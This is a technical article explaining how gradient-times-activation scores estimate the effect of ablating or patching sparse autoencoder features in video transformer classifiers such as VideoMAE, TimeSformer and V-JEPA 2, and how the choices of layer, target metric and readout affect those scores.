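# Gradient attribution for sparse features in video classifiers

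## Video transformers, sparse features and the question of what drives a prediction

Gradient attribution for sparse features is a method for estimating which parts of a neural network's internal state led it to a particular output. A video classifier takes a clip a few seconds long and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pushing something from left to right". Inside the classifier, the clip is represented as a large array of numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can rewrite that array as a sum of a few reusable features, such as a hand or a flat surface. The gradient of the label's score, which is its rate of change with respect to each feature, then gives a quick estimate of how much each feature contributed.

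All of these pieces are in use separately. As of October 2026, though, no published study appears to have scored sparse features in a video classifier by gradient and then checked each score against the effect of removing that feature. Most of the evidence on the method's accuracy comes from language and still-image models, and applying it to video takes some care.

### From a clip to a class

Many current video classifiers are transformers, an architecture that came to vision from language processing. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, which in text stand for words or pieces of words. For video, the clip must first be divided into pieces that can be turned into vectors. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) takes 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts the stack into cubes two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side, which gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 cubes. A learned linear map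 turns the 1,536 colour values in each cube into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The network keeps one token for every cube and updates it from layer to layer.

TimeSformer, the model that Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021), in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, introduced, cuts each frame separately, so its tokens have no depth in time. Eight frames of 196 patches happen to give 1,568 tokens again. The first step is

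$$z^{(0)}_{(p,t)} = E\,x_{(p,t)} + e^{pos}_{(p,t)}$$

where $x_{(p,t)}$ is the list of pixel values in patch $p$ of frame $t$, $E$ is the learned matrix, and $e^{pos}_{(p,t)}$ is a learned vector that marks where and when the patch occurs. The more recent V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained on over a million hours of internet video, uses the same two-frame cubes as VideoMAE. It marks position differently, by rotating three segments of the vector through angles that depend on time, height and width. With 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels it has 2,048 tokens.

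The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in the base version of VideoMAE. Each block begins with attention, the step that moves information between tokens. From its current vector every token computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and token $i$ weights token $j$ by

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query vector and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The block adds the weighted sum of the values, after a further linear map, to token $i$. A small network then processes each token on its own and adds its result as well. Since both steps add to the vector and neither overwrites it, a token is a running total, and its activation at a given layer is the value of that total so far.

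VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 compare every token with every other token in the clip. In TimeSformer, a token first attends to the same position in the other frames, then to the other positions in its own frame. With 196 patches per frame and eight frames, this cuts the comparisons per token from 1,569 to 206 (both counts include an extra token that doesn't represent a patch). How much attention across frames matters depends on the labels. Bertasius and colleagues also trained a version that attends only within single frames. On Kinetics-400, a set of 400 human actions that can often be identified from the setting, it reached 76.9% accuracy, against 78.0% for the full TimeSformer. On Something-Something V2, whose 174 classes depend on how people move objects, it reached 36.6%, against 59.5% for the full model.

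After a few blocks of mixing, the token for the lower left corner of frame three may contain information from anywhere in the clip. Anyone explaining a prediction can therefore treat a token's position only as a loose guide to what the token represents.

The last stage, the readout, turns the final tokens into one logit per class. A logit is a raw score before conversion to a probability, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. TimeSformer computes the logits from its extra token, whereas Assran and colleagues train a separate four-layer probe on all of V-JEPA 2's tokens and keep the rest of the network frozen. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE first learn without labels by filling in hidden parts of clips, so for them "the classifier" means the pretrained network plus the fine-tuning or readout added later. Two classifiers built on the same encoder can use the same activations differently.

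### Why single neurons are a poor unit

A VideoMAE activation is a list of 768 numbers for each token, and each coordinate can loosely be called a neuron. Researchers have tried for years to match the neurons of image models to named concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works poorly because one concept may be spread over several neurons, and one neuron may encode several concepts. The usual explanation is that a network with 768 coordinates and thousands of concepts to represent cannot reserve a coordinate for each. It can, however, give each concept its own direction in the 768-dimensional space, provided the directions can overlap a little.

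Video models look similarly crowded. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, fed a fine-tuned VideoMAE 3,000 synthetic clips of a white ball on a grey background. They tested whether each of the last layer's 768 coordinates varied with the ball's motion in a way that the ball's position alone could not explain, and 707 passed. The layer evidently encodes motion, but if nearly every coordinate carries some of it, we learn little from finding that a particular one does.

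### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the crowded coordinates with a longer list of directions, of which only a few are in use at any one token. The version that Stevens and colleagues apply to image models, and that Li and colleagues apply to video, takes an activation $x$ of length $d$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

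The first equation is the encoder. It produces $n$ numbers, with $n$ much larger than $d$, and the ReLU sets every negative one to zero. The second is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activation from those numbers. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one feature: $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at this token, and the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$ below, is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation. The rebuilt vector never matches exactly. The difference $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, and with it included the decomposition is an identity:

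$$x = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\,d_i + e$$

In Stevens and colleagues' example of an image model that identifies birds, one $f_i$ might indicate blue plumage. The SAE learns its dictionary from activations alone, without being told to look for plumage, and people name the features afterwards by looking at the images or clips on which each one is most active.

For VideoMAE, Li and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 features, eight times the width of the activation, on roughly 6.3 million tokens from 4,000 Something-Something V2 clips. The SAE processes each token separately with the same dictionary, so each feature has 1,568 activations per clip, most of them zero. When they repeated the moving-ball test on the features, 637 gave a usable result, and 109 of those tracked motion. That share is far smaller than among the raw coordinates, but they caution against a direct comparison because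 most of the dictionary never responds to such a simple stimulus.

The error term $e$ is large enough to matter. On held-out activations, the features explained 59% of the variance in the fine-tuned VideoMAE, 67% in V-JEPA 2 and at least 90% in TimeSformer. About two fifths of the variance in VideoMAE is therefore in $e$. The readout still receives $e$, but the variance alone does not show how much the readout depends on it.

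Something has to force most of the $f_i$ to zero, and there are two common ways of doing it. An L1-penalised SAE minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

so that every unit of activation costs something and a feature stays on only if it improves the reconstruction enough to pay for itself. The number of active features can differ from token to token, and the penalty also pulls down the activations of the features that survive. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and imposes a quota: it keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and zeroes the others. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set $k$ to 64 in a dictionary of 6,144.

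The quota gives exact control over sparsity, but it makes each feature's activation depend on the other features' activations. A feature ranked 64th in one frame can drop to 65th in the next and be set to zero, even though the scene has barely changed. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this effect by correlating each feature's activation with its value one frame later. The average correlation was 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the raw activations. They used DINOv2, an image model run frame by frame, so the drop may be a different size in VideoMAE. Li and colleagues gave this flicker as their reason for choosing the L1 penalty for their video SAEs.

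### Changing a feature and rerunning the network

Because the decomposition is a sum, an experimenter can alter one ingredient and leave the others alone. The procedure of Stevens and colleagues is to encode the activation, set the reconstruction error aside, overwrite the chosen entries of $f$, decode, add the error back, and run the rest of the network on the result. If $f'$ is the edited list, most of the terms cancel and the new activation is

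$$x' = x + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

Because the reconstruction error is added back, editing one feature only shifts the activation along that feature's decoder direction. Running the network on $\hat{x}$ alone would discard two fifths of the variance in VideoMAE before any feature was edited, and the change in the logits would mix the feature's effect with the damage from the poor reconstruction.

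We still need to choose $f'_i$. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which subtracts the feature's whole contribution at that token. Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over a set of reference clips, which subtracts only the feature's deviation from that average. Activation patching sets it to the feature's value in a chosen second clip, such as one where the hand pushes the other way. Suppose a feature has activation 4 at some token, averages 1 over the reference clips, and has activation 6 at the matching token of the second clip. Zero ablation shifts the token by $-4d_i$, mean ablation by $-3d_i$, and patching by $+2d_i$.

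A feature that is rarely active has an average activation close to zero, so setting it to zero and setting it to its average are nearly the same ablation. The two differ more for a feature that is active in almost every clip. Setting such a feature to zero puts the network in a state that ordinary video would seldom produce, so a large effect may reflect that unusual state as much as the feature's role.

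These operations let us define what drives a prediction as the features that, if changed, would change the predicted class. A feature can be present without meeting this definition. For example, a feature for table tops may be strongly active throughout a clip of someone pushing a cup, even though the readout does not use it to tell left from right. Stevens and colleagues make this point against methods that only match activations to human concepts, since a correlation between the two does not show that the concept causes the model's behaviour. An intervention can show causation, at least for the particular change that the experimenter made. The same feature might matter a good deal under zero ablation and hardly at all under mean ablation, because the two change its activation differently.

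A single edit often doesn't change the predicted label, so the change in a logit, or in the gap between two logits, is more informative than a count of flipped labels. For example, if "left to right" has a logit of 7.2 and "right to left" has 6.9, an edit that lowers the first by 0.2 removes two thirds of the gap without changing the prediction.

### Counting the experiments

Ablation directly tests what drives a prediction, but it requires many experiments. VideoMAE has 1,568 tokens per clip and the dictionary has 6,144 features, which makes 9,633,792 feature-token pairs. Most are inactive and need no test, because zero-ablating them changes nothing. Li and colleagues report an average of 40.5 active features per token in the fine-tuned VideoMAE, which leaves about 63,500 active pairs. The same multiplication gives the following counts for the other models and for the TopK dictionary.

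| Model and layer | SAE | Tokens per clip | Dictionary size | All pairs | Active features per token | Active pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE (fine-tuned), last | L1, Li and colleagues | 1,568 | 6,144 | 9.6 million | 40.5 | about 63,500 |
| VideoMAE (pretrained), last | TopK, Dokme and Vishwanath | 1,568 | 6,144 | 9.6 million | 64 | about 100,400 |
| V-JEPA 2, last | L1, Li and colleagues | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16.8 million | 57.5 | about 117,800 |
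| TimeSformer, last but one | L1, Li and colleagues | 1,569 | 6,144 | 9.6 million | 3.4 | about 5,300 |

Each active pair needs its own forward pass. At an illustrative rate of a hundred passes a second, one VideoMAE clip would take over ten minutes. A test set of 1,740 clips, ten for each class of Something-Something V2, would take nearly thirteen days, and this would give only the effects of single edits at one layer. Mean ablation and patching require even more passes because they can give inactive features nonzero values, so all 9.6 million pairs have to be tested.

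Each pass only needs to rerun the part of the network above the edited layer. After the last block, that part is just the readout, so passes take the most computation when the edit is in the early and middle layers. An experimenter can also ablate a feature at all of its tokens together, which limits the number of passes to 6,144 per clip but does not show where or when the feature mattered.

Computing a gradient avoids this repetition. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train these networks, starts from one output number and works backwards to compute its derivative with respect to every activation. One backward pass takes a small multiple of the compute of a forward pass, however many features the dictionary has. It gives a gradient vector at each token, and the dot product of that vector with $d_i$ is the slope of the logit along feature $i$. Multiplying the slope by the proposed change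 in the feature's activation gives its attribution score, an estimate of how much the edit would change the logit. One pass is enough to score all 9.6 million pairs, including the inactive ones, and switching from zero ablation to mean ablation requires redoing only the multiplication.

This saving depends on the assumption that the slope stays constant as a feature is ablated. The slope is measured at the exact activation the clip produced, but ablation moves that activation a finite distance. The slope may change over that distance because the signal still has to pass through any softmaxes and other nonlinear functions in later layers.

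## How a gradient scores a sparse feature

An attribution score multiplies a slope by a distance, which is the proposed change in the feature's activation. To derive the slope, start from the SAE's decomposition of the token at position $t$ in the clip:

$$x_t = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_{i,t}\,d_i + e_t$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) starts from the same equation in language models. The algebra does not depend on what the tokens represent, so it applies unchanged to video. The accuracy of the estimate may differ, however, because it depends on the layers above the SAE.

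### The slope along one feature

Let $L$ be the number we want to explain, for now the logit of the predicted class, and let $g_t$ be the gradient that the backward pass gives at token $t$:

$$g_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}$$

For VideoMAE, the gradient at a token is a list of 768 numbers. The $j$-th is the rate at which the logit changes as coordinate $j$ of that token increases and every other number in the layer stays fixed.

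Now raise the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. The token moves by $\delta d_i$, so its $j$-th coordinate moves by $\delta d_{i,j}$. The chain rule adds up the effects of these small moves:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_{i,t}} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,j}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t,j}}{\partial f_{i,t}} = \sum_j g_{t,j}\,d_{i,j} = d_i \cdot g_t$$

This dot product is the logit's sensitivity to the feature. In a toy network with three coordinates, a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a sensitivity of 0.12 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.2. The logit is most sensitive to the second coordinate, but the feature doesn't change that coordinate, so it adds nothing. If a decoder direction is perpendicular to the gradient, the sensitivity is zero however active the feature is.

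A feature has the same decoder direction at every token, but the gradient varies, so a hand feature can raise the logit in one frame and lower it in another. Multiplying the gradients by the decoder matrix gives all the sensitivities. For VideoMAE and a dictionary of 6,144 features, this takes about 7.4 billion multiplications. Zero ablation needs sensitivities only for the roughly 63,500 active token-feature pairs, which take about 49 million multiplications.

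This derivation does not involve the encoder. The experimenter overwrites $f_{i,t}$ after the encoder has run, so the derivative treats it as an independent variable. An inactive feature therefore has a well-defined sensitivity, even though the encoder's ReLU is flat there. Similarly, removing the 64th feature in a TopK SAE does not activate the 65th. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make the same point about language models: the encoder's threshold affects the size of the edit but not the gradient.

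### From slope to score

Suppose the experimenter moves the feature from $f_{i,t}$ to some new value $f'_{i,t}$. If the slope stays the same all the way, the logit changes by

$$\hat\Delta_{i,t} = (f'_{i,t} - f_{i,t})\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

This estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion and ignores all higher-order terms. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching differ only in the value of $f'_{i,t}$, so all three use the same sensitivity.

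The table gives a worked example for three imaginary features at one token of a clip in which someone pushes a cup from left to right. The output is the "left to right" logit. In the second clip, the hand pushes the cup from right to left.

| | Hand | Table top | Leftward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.5 |
| Average over reference clips | 0.5 | 6 | 0.1 |
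| Activation in the second clip | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated effect of zero ablation | −0.6 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Estimated effect of mean ablation | −0.5 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Estimated effect of patching | +0.4 | 0 | −2.0 |

The table-top feature is by far the most active, yet removing it should lower the logit by only 0.08, compared with 0.6 for the hand feature. Patching gives a third ranking. The table is the same in both clips, so its feature has an estimated effect of zero, and the largest estimated effect belongs to a feature that was inactive in the original clip. That estimate deserves more suspicion than the others because it assumes that the slope at zero activation stays constant over a change of four units.

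A feature that supports the class gets a negative number under zero ablation, because removing it lowers the logit. Many people prefer to report the feature's contribution, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed:

$$c_{i,t} = f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t) = -\hat\Delta^{\,zero}_{i,t}$$

By this convention, the hand scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the table top scores 8 × 0.01 = 0.08. The two conventions are easy to mix up. In *Attribution Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda multiplied an attention weight by its gradient and described the product as an approximation to zero ablation. A commenter pointed out that zero ablation should carry a minus sign. Nanda agreed, and explained that he had wanted positive numbers to mean "important". Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the sign issue by taking absolute values,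 which is fine for finding components that matter but hides whether a component supports the class or counts against it.

Another advantage of the contribution over the sensitivity is that it doesn't depend on the feature's scale. Doubling a feature's decoder vector and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the sensitivity. The contribution stays the same because the halved activation cancels the doubled sensitivity. Marks and colleagues set their decoder vectors to unit length, which fixes the scale. In an SAE without that constraint, differences in sensitivity partly reflect the lengths of the decoder vectors.

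### Where the formula came from

Multiplying a gradient by the value it is taken with respect to is older than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, credit "gradient times input" to a 2017 paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje. The method was meant to sharpen attribution maps, which until then had often shown the gradient alone. In 2018, Kim and colleagues applied gradients to activations inside the network with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They collected examples of a concept, trained a linear classifier to find its direction in an image model's activations, and took the derivative of the class score along that direction. This derivative is $d_i \cdot g$, except that the direction is learned from labelled examples instead of taken from an SAE.

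In a post that later papers date to 2022 or 2023, Nanda used the gradient to estimate the results of activation patching. His example compares two prompts for the language model GPT-2 Small. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which "Mary" should complete. In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". Activation patching copies an activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the output moves towards "Mary". Instead of rerunning the model with the patch, Nanda multiplied the difference between the two activations by the gradient from the second run.

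Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, Nanda estimated that patching each head at each of 100 tokens would take 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting the backward pass as roughly two, or about 1/30,000 of the compute for patching. He presented the method as a way to find candidates, which a researcher should then check with real patches.

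The gradient has to come from the run the experimenter edits. Nanda edits the second run, whereas Marks and colleagues edit the original run and insert values from the second. Swapping the two runs reverses the sign of the distance but also changes the slope, so the two estimates need not be equal and opposite. For video, patching a leftward clip into a rightward one is therefore a separate measurement from doing the reverse.

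Most of the later development has also been in language models. Syed and colleagues applied the estimate to the connections between components, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examines where it fails. Marks and colleagues applied it to SAE features, the version a video classifier would need.

### What the scores add up to

Since the estimate is linear, the contributions at one token have a simple sum:

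$$\sum_i f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t) = g_t \cdot \sum_i f_{i,t}\,d_i = g_t \cdot (\hat{x}_t - b_{dec})$$

The right-hand side is the gradient times the reconstruction without its bias. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* derives this sum for still-image transformers and uses it as a score for each image patch. Multiplying the gradient by the whole activation gives two more terms:

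$$g_t \cdot x_t = \sum_i f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t) + g_t \cdot b_{dec} + g_t \cdot e_t$$

If the hand and table-top features are the only ones active at a token, their contributions sum to 0.68. Suppose the bias term is 0.05 and the error term is −0.25, making the total 0.48. The error term doesn't belong to any feature, so someone who ranks the features and inspects the top hundred won't see it.

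This leftover error is what the encoder failed to assign to any feature at this token. It may well point partly along features in the dictionary, especially when an L1 penalty has pulled their activations down. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers* describes the error as coming from gradient directions orthogonal to the learned features, but that cannot be literally true of a large dictionary. The SAEs in question have 49,152 decoder directions in a 768-dimensional space, and that many directions will normally span the whole space, leaving no direction orthogonal to all of them.

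The fraction of variance in the error does not determine the size of $g_t \cdot e_t$. The error could be almost orthogonal to the gradient and hardly affect the logit, or it could align with the gradient and outweigh every feature. Computing $g_t \cdot e_t$ takes one extra dot product per token, using the gradient from the same backward pass. Marks and colleagues routinely score the error at each token as one more component.

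Their results are a reason to take the error seriously. In two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they kept only selected components and measured how much of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects remained. Removing the errors of the SAEs on the running total that each token carries between blocks severely disrupted the models. In Pythia, those SAEs explain between 85% and 96% of the variance, far more than the 59% in VideoMAE. However, the test removed errors at many layers at once, and a video study might use only one layer. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes a similar collapse in Gemma-2-2B, but restoring a small group of features in the middle-to-late layers repaired the damage. The researchers suggest that the errors may hold intermediate versions of features, though they did not get far enough to confirm it.

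Because scores add, a researcher can also sum one feature's scores across all the tokens in a clip to estimate the effect of removing it everywhere. Marks and colleagues sum across positions when their texts have no common layout, and keep positions separate when words at the same position play the same role in every example. The sum can hide a feature whose contributions cancel, such as +0.5 in one frame and −0.5 in another. Adding scores across layers is a mistake, as Nanda warns, because part of an early feature's effect passes through later features, and the total would count it more than once.

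The sum of the scores over all features and tokens is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing every feature in the layer at once. It is not a reliable forecast of that effect, because this is about the largest edit possible and a constant slope is least plausible for it. The sum also will not generally equal the logit.

### Why the error goes back in

The simplest method is to run the unmodified network, save the gradient at the chosen layer and multiply it by the decoder directions. This includes the error automatically, because the network runs on the original activation. Marks and colleagues mention this method, but they want scores for many layers together, so they insert the SAE into the network and rebuild each activation as features plus bias plus error. The values stay the same, but the software tracks the feature activations and computes their gradients along with the rest.

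In this second route, the obvious way to code the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, gives every feature a gradient of zero, because any change a feature makes to $\hat{x}$ is cancelled by an opposite change in $e$. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating $e$ as a constant, which gives the correct gradient for each feature. Doing so also blocks the gradient from reaching earlier layers, so they copy the gradient straight past the SAE. For a single layer, both routes give the same scores.

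Leaving out the reconstruction error is simpler, and some methods do so as standard. In the framework of Fel and colleagues, the rest of the network receives only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so the gradient is taken at $\hat{x}$ instead of at $x$. If leaving out the error changes the predicted class, the scores explain a different prediction from the one the classifier made on the original input.

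### Which output to explain

So far $L$ has been a logit, but the same derivation works for any number that varies smoothly with the activations. It does not work for the predicted label, which stays constant until it flips and so has zero gradient almost everywhere.

A single logit is easy to interpret but has no fixed zero point. Adding 1 to all 174 logits of a Something-Something V2 classifier changes no probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. A feature that raises every logit by 0.6 would therefore score 0.6 for the "left to right" class without making that class more probable.

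Taking the difference between two logits removes this shared part. The hand feature has a sensitivity of 0.2 for "left to right". If its sensitivity for "right to left" is 0.18, its contributions to the two logits are 0.60 and 0.54. Its contribution to the difference is only 0.06, because a hand is evidence of pushing but only weak evidence of the direction. Marks and colleagues use the equivalent quantity for verbs, the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". The drawback is that someone has to choose the rival class, and the scores explain only the choice between those two classes.

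The log-probability of the predicted class needs no rival. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the logit and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$. A feature's score for the log-probability is its score for the logit minus a weighted average of its scores for all the classes, so whatever it adds to every class equally cancels. The usual training loss is $-\log p_c$ for the correct class and gives the same scores with the sign reversed. On a misclassified clip, the loss refers to the correct class, so the scores explain what counts against the right answer and may have little to do with the label the model gave.

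Using the probability itself as the target multiplies these scores by $p_c$. Both the probability and the log-probability have another problem when the classifier is confident. The next table gives the hand feature's contribution to each target, with only two classes for simplicity. The logit for "left to right" leads by 0.3 in one column, as in the earlier example with logits of 7.2 and 6.9, and by 6 in the other.

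| Target | Lead of 0.3 (probability 57%) | Lead of 6 (probability 99.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logit difference | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Log-probability | 0.026 | 0.00015 |
| Probability | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| Loss | −0.026 | −0.00015 |

The feature has the same effect on the logits in both columns, but when the prediction is confident, the probability has almost no room to rise, so its slope flattens. Within a single two-class clip this is harmless, because every feature's score shrinks by the same factor. In an average over many clips, however, the uncertain ones will dominate. The flattening also makes probability a poor guide to large edits, since a patch that recovers half of the gap between two answers can barely change it. Nanda therefore recommends against using probability, preferring the logit difference when there are two natural answers and otherwise the logit or log-probability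 of the correct one. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer and standardise it within each task.

The logit difference can rise either because an edit supports the first class or because it damages the second. Nanda encountered this ambiguity when patching between a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, with "Paris" minus "Rome" as the target. Patches at two words affected this difference, and he suspected that one brought in information about the Eiffel Tower while the other only disrupted information about the Colosseum. In a video classifier, reporting the two logits alongside their difference would distinguish these cases, and the extra backward pass takes little compute.

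These choices affect real interventions as well as gradient estimates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the pitfalls of different metrics, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) examines the effect of the metric systematically. Some researchers measure an edit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edited network's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Syed and colleagues point out that this divergence is zero before any edit and can never be negative, so the unedited network is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every attribution score is therefore zero, even though a real ablation would give a usable number. The squared change in a logit has the same problem.

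### When the estimate is exact

If everything above the SAE is linear, the slope is constant and the estimate has no error. Write the logit as $L = w \cdot x + b$. The gradient is $w$ at every point, and removing feature $i$ lowers the logit by

$$L(x) - L(x - f_i d_i) = f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

which is the feature's activation times its sensitivity. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value, averages a constant and gives the same result when the baseline is zero. Gradient times activation, integrated gradients and zero ablation therefore agree exactly. So do joint edits: removing two features lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, whatever else is active.

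Fel and colleagues worked out this case for image classifiers of the convolutional type, which end in a linear map from the last layer of activations to the logits. They decomposed that last layer into concepts, which play the part of SAE features, and compared several ways of scoring them. Their proofs use three tests. One removes concepts from the highest score down and tracks how fast the logit falls, another adds them to an empty activation, and the third removes random groups and correlates the change in the output with the summed scores. Gradient times activation, integrated gradients, ablation and a random-masking method called RISE all achieve the best possible result on all three. (The appendix prints integrated gradients with an extra factor of one half, which does not follow from the definition and makes no difference to the ranking.)

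The gradient alone has no such guarantee, even here. Its score is $w \cdot d_i$ for every image, so a concept gets the same score whether it is absent or fills the frame. A variant that measures how much the gradient varies under random noise gives every concept a score of zero, because the gradient of a linear function is constant.

A video classifier comes close to the linear case if it averages the last layer's tokens and applies one linear map. With $T$ tokens and a weight vector $w_c$ for class $c$, the gradient at every token is $w_c / T$, and the contribution is

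$$c_{i,t} = \frac{f_{i,t}\,(w_c \cdot d_i)}{T}$$

In VideoMAE, which has 1,568 tokens, a feature with activation 3 and $w_c \cdot d_i = 2$ contributes about 0.004 if it is active at one token, and 6 if it is equally active at all of them. (The sensitivities of 0.2 in the earlier example would be implausibly large for single tokens in such a model.) Many transformers also normalise the vector just before the final map, dividing it by the spread of its coordinates. Removing a feature changes that spread, so the gradient score is no longer exact. The four-layer probe that Assran and colleagues place on V-JEPA 2 is even less linear.

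*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) makes more of GPT-2 Small linear by combining SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input. The paths through the small per-token networks and through the values that attention carries then become strictly linear, so their effects need no approximation. Nanda suggests holding the attention weights fixed so that attention becomes a weighted sum. Either way, the scores leave out a feature's influence on where later layers attend, which could be much of a motion feature's effect in a video model.

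In an ordinary network, the estimate should get worse further from the output, as Nanda expects, because more nonlinear steps lie in between. Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet50, an image classifier. Averaged over eight scoring methods, the scores predicted the effect of removing or adding concepts better in later blocks than in earlier ones. Linearity may not explain all of this improvement, since the concepts also fitted the activations better towards the end of the network.

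## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the comparison in a video model

An experimenter can attach an SAE after any block of a video classifier. Whether the features there can affect the logit depends on the readout, so the readout is the place to start.

### What the readout does to the gradient

Bertasius and colleagues compute TimeSformer's logits from one extra token, called the class token. They normalise it after the last block and pass it through a small network with one hidden layer. The model does not use the other 1,568 tokens from that block, so the logit's gradient with respect to them is exactly zero, and every feature on them scores zero however active it is. These zeros are correct, because ablating those features would not change the logit.

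One block earlier, the patch tokens still affect the output, because attention in the last block moves information from them to the class token. Li and colleagues count layers from zero, so TimeSformer's last layer is layer 11. In their SAE for that layer, 13 features passed the moving-ball test for motion. But they used an SAE at layer 10 to measure how removing features affects accuracy, because the classifier uses only the class token from layer 11.

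VideoMAE has no class token among its 1,568 tokens, which points to a readout that averages them. Anyone using a particular checkpoint should confirm this in its code. An average followed by a linear map gives every token the same gradient, as shown earlier. This remains true if the average of the $T$ tokens goes through any other function $h$, such as a normalisation followed by a linear map:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{T}\,\nabla h(m), \qquad m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t$$

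If the readout normalises each token before averaging, however, the gradients will differ somewhat between tokens.

Because the gradient is the same at every last-layer token, a map of a feature's contributions is just its activation map multiplied by a constant. The average also ignores order, so rearranging the last layer's tokens leaves the logit unchanged. If such a classifier distinguishes left-to-right from right-to-left motion, the individual tokens must already contain information about direction or about when things happened. The four-layer probe on V-JEPA 2, however, contains attention, so its gradient can vary from token to token.

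To distinguish these cases quickly, one can backpropagate a single logit to the last layer and compare the gradients at several tokens. If only the class token has a nonzero gradient, the SAE for patch tokens has to go at least one block earlier. If all the gradients are equal, the readout averages the tokens first, and an earlier layer will be more useful for studying timing.

### How far back to go

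Moving the SAE to an earlier layer tends to make the gradient estimate less accurate, but the tokens there have mixed less information with each other, so their positions are a better guide to what they represent.

The features also change with depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features from every layer of three still-image transformers, including 6,600 labelled by hand. One first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lines up with the patch grid, while a sixth-layer feature responds to the foreheads of various animals. People found features in the early and late layers easier to interpret than those in the middle, which often represented things like the space between two objects.

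For motion, the middle layers may be the better choice in at least one video model, V-JEPA 2. Li and colleagues applied their moving-ball test to its raw coordinates at three depths and found that 51.3% tracked motion after block 6, 83.6% after block 12 and 28.7% after block 24, the last block. Someone who looked only at the last layer could therefore miss much of what V-JEPA 2 represents about movement. In the fine-tuned VideoMAE, the share rose with depth, from 66.0% to 92.1%. These percentages are for raw coordinates, not SAE features, and a coordinate can track motion without affecting the label.

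### Tracing a class-token feature to the patches

One can also train an SAE on the class token. Features there have a short path to the logit but no position in the clip. A second gradient can link them to features that have a position.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, worked this out for DINOv3, a still-image transformer. They trained one SAE on the class token after the last block and another on the patch tokens one block earlier. To explain a class-token feature $j$, they treat its activation $a_j$ as the output and backpropagate to the patch tokens. The contribution of patch feature $k$ at patch $p$ is then

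$$s_{k,p} = f_{k,p}\left(d_k \cdot \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_p}\right)$$

This is the ordinary contribution with $a_j$ in place of a logit, so the gradient also passes through the encoder of the class-token SAE, which produces $a_j$. If feature $j$ is inactive, the encoder's gradient is zero and every patch feature scores zero, so the method works only for active class-token features.

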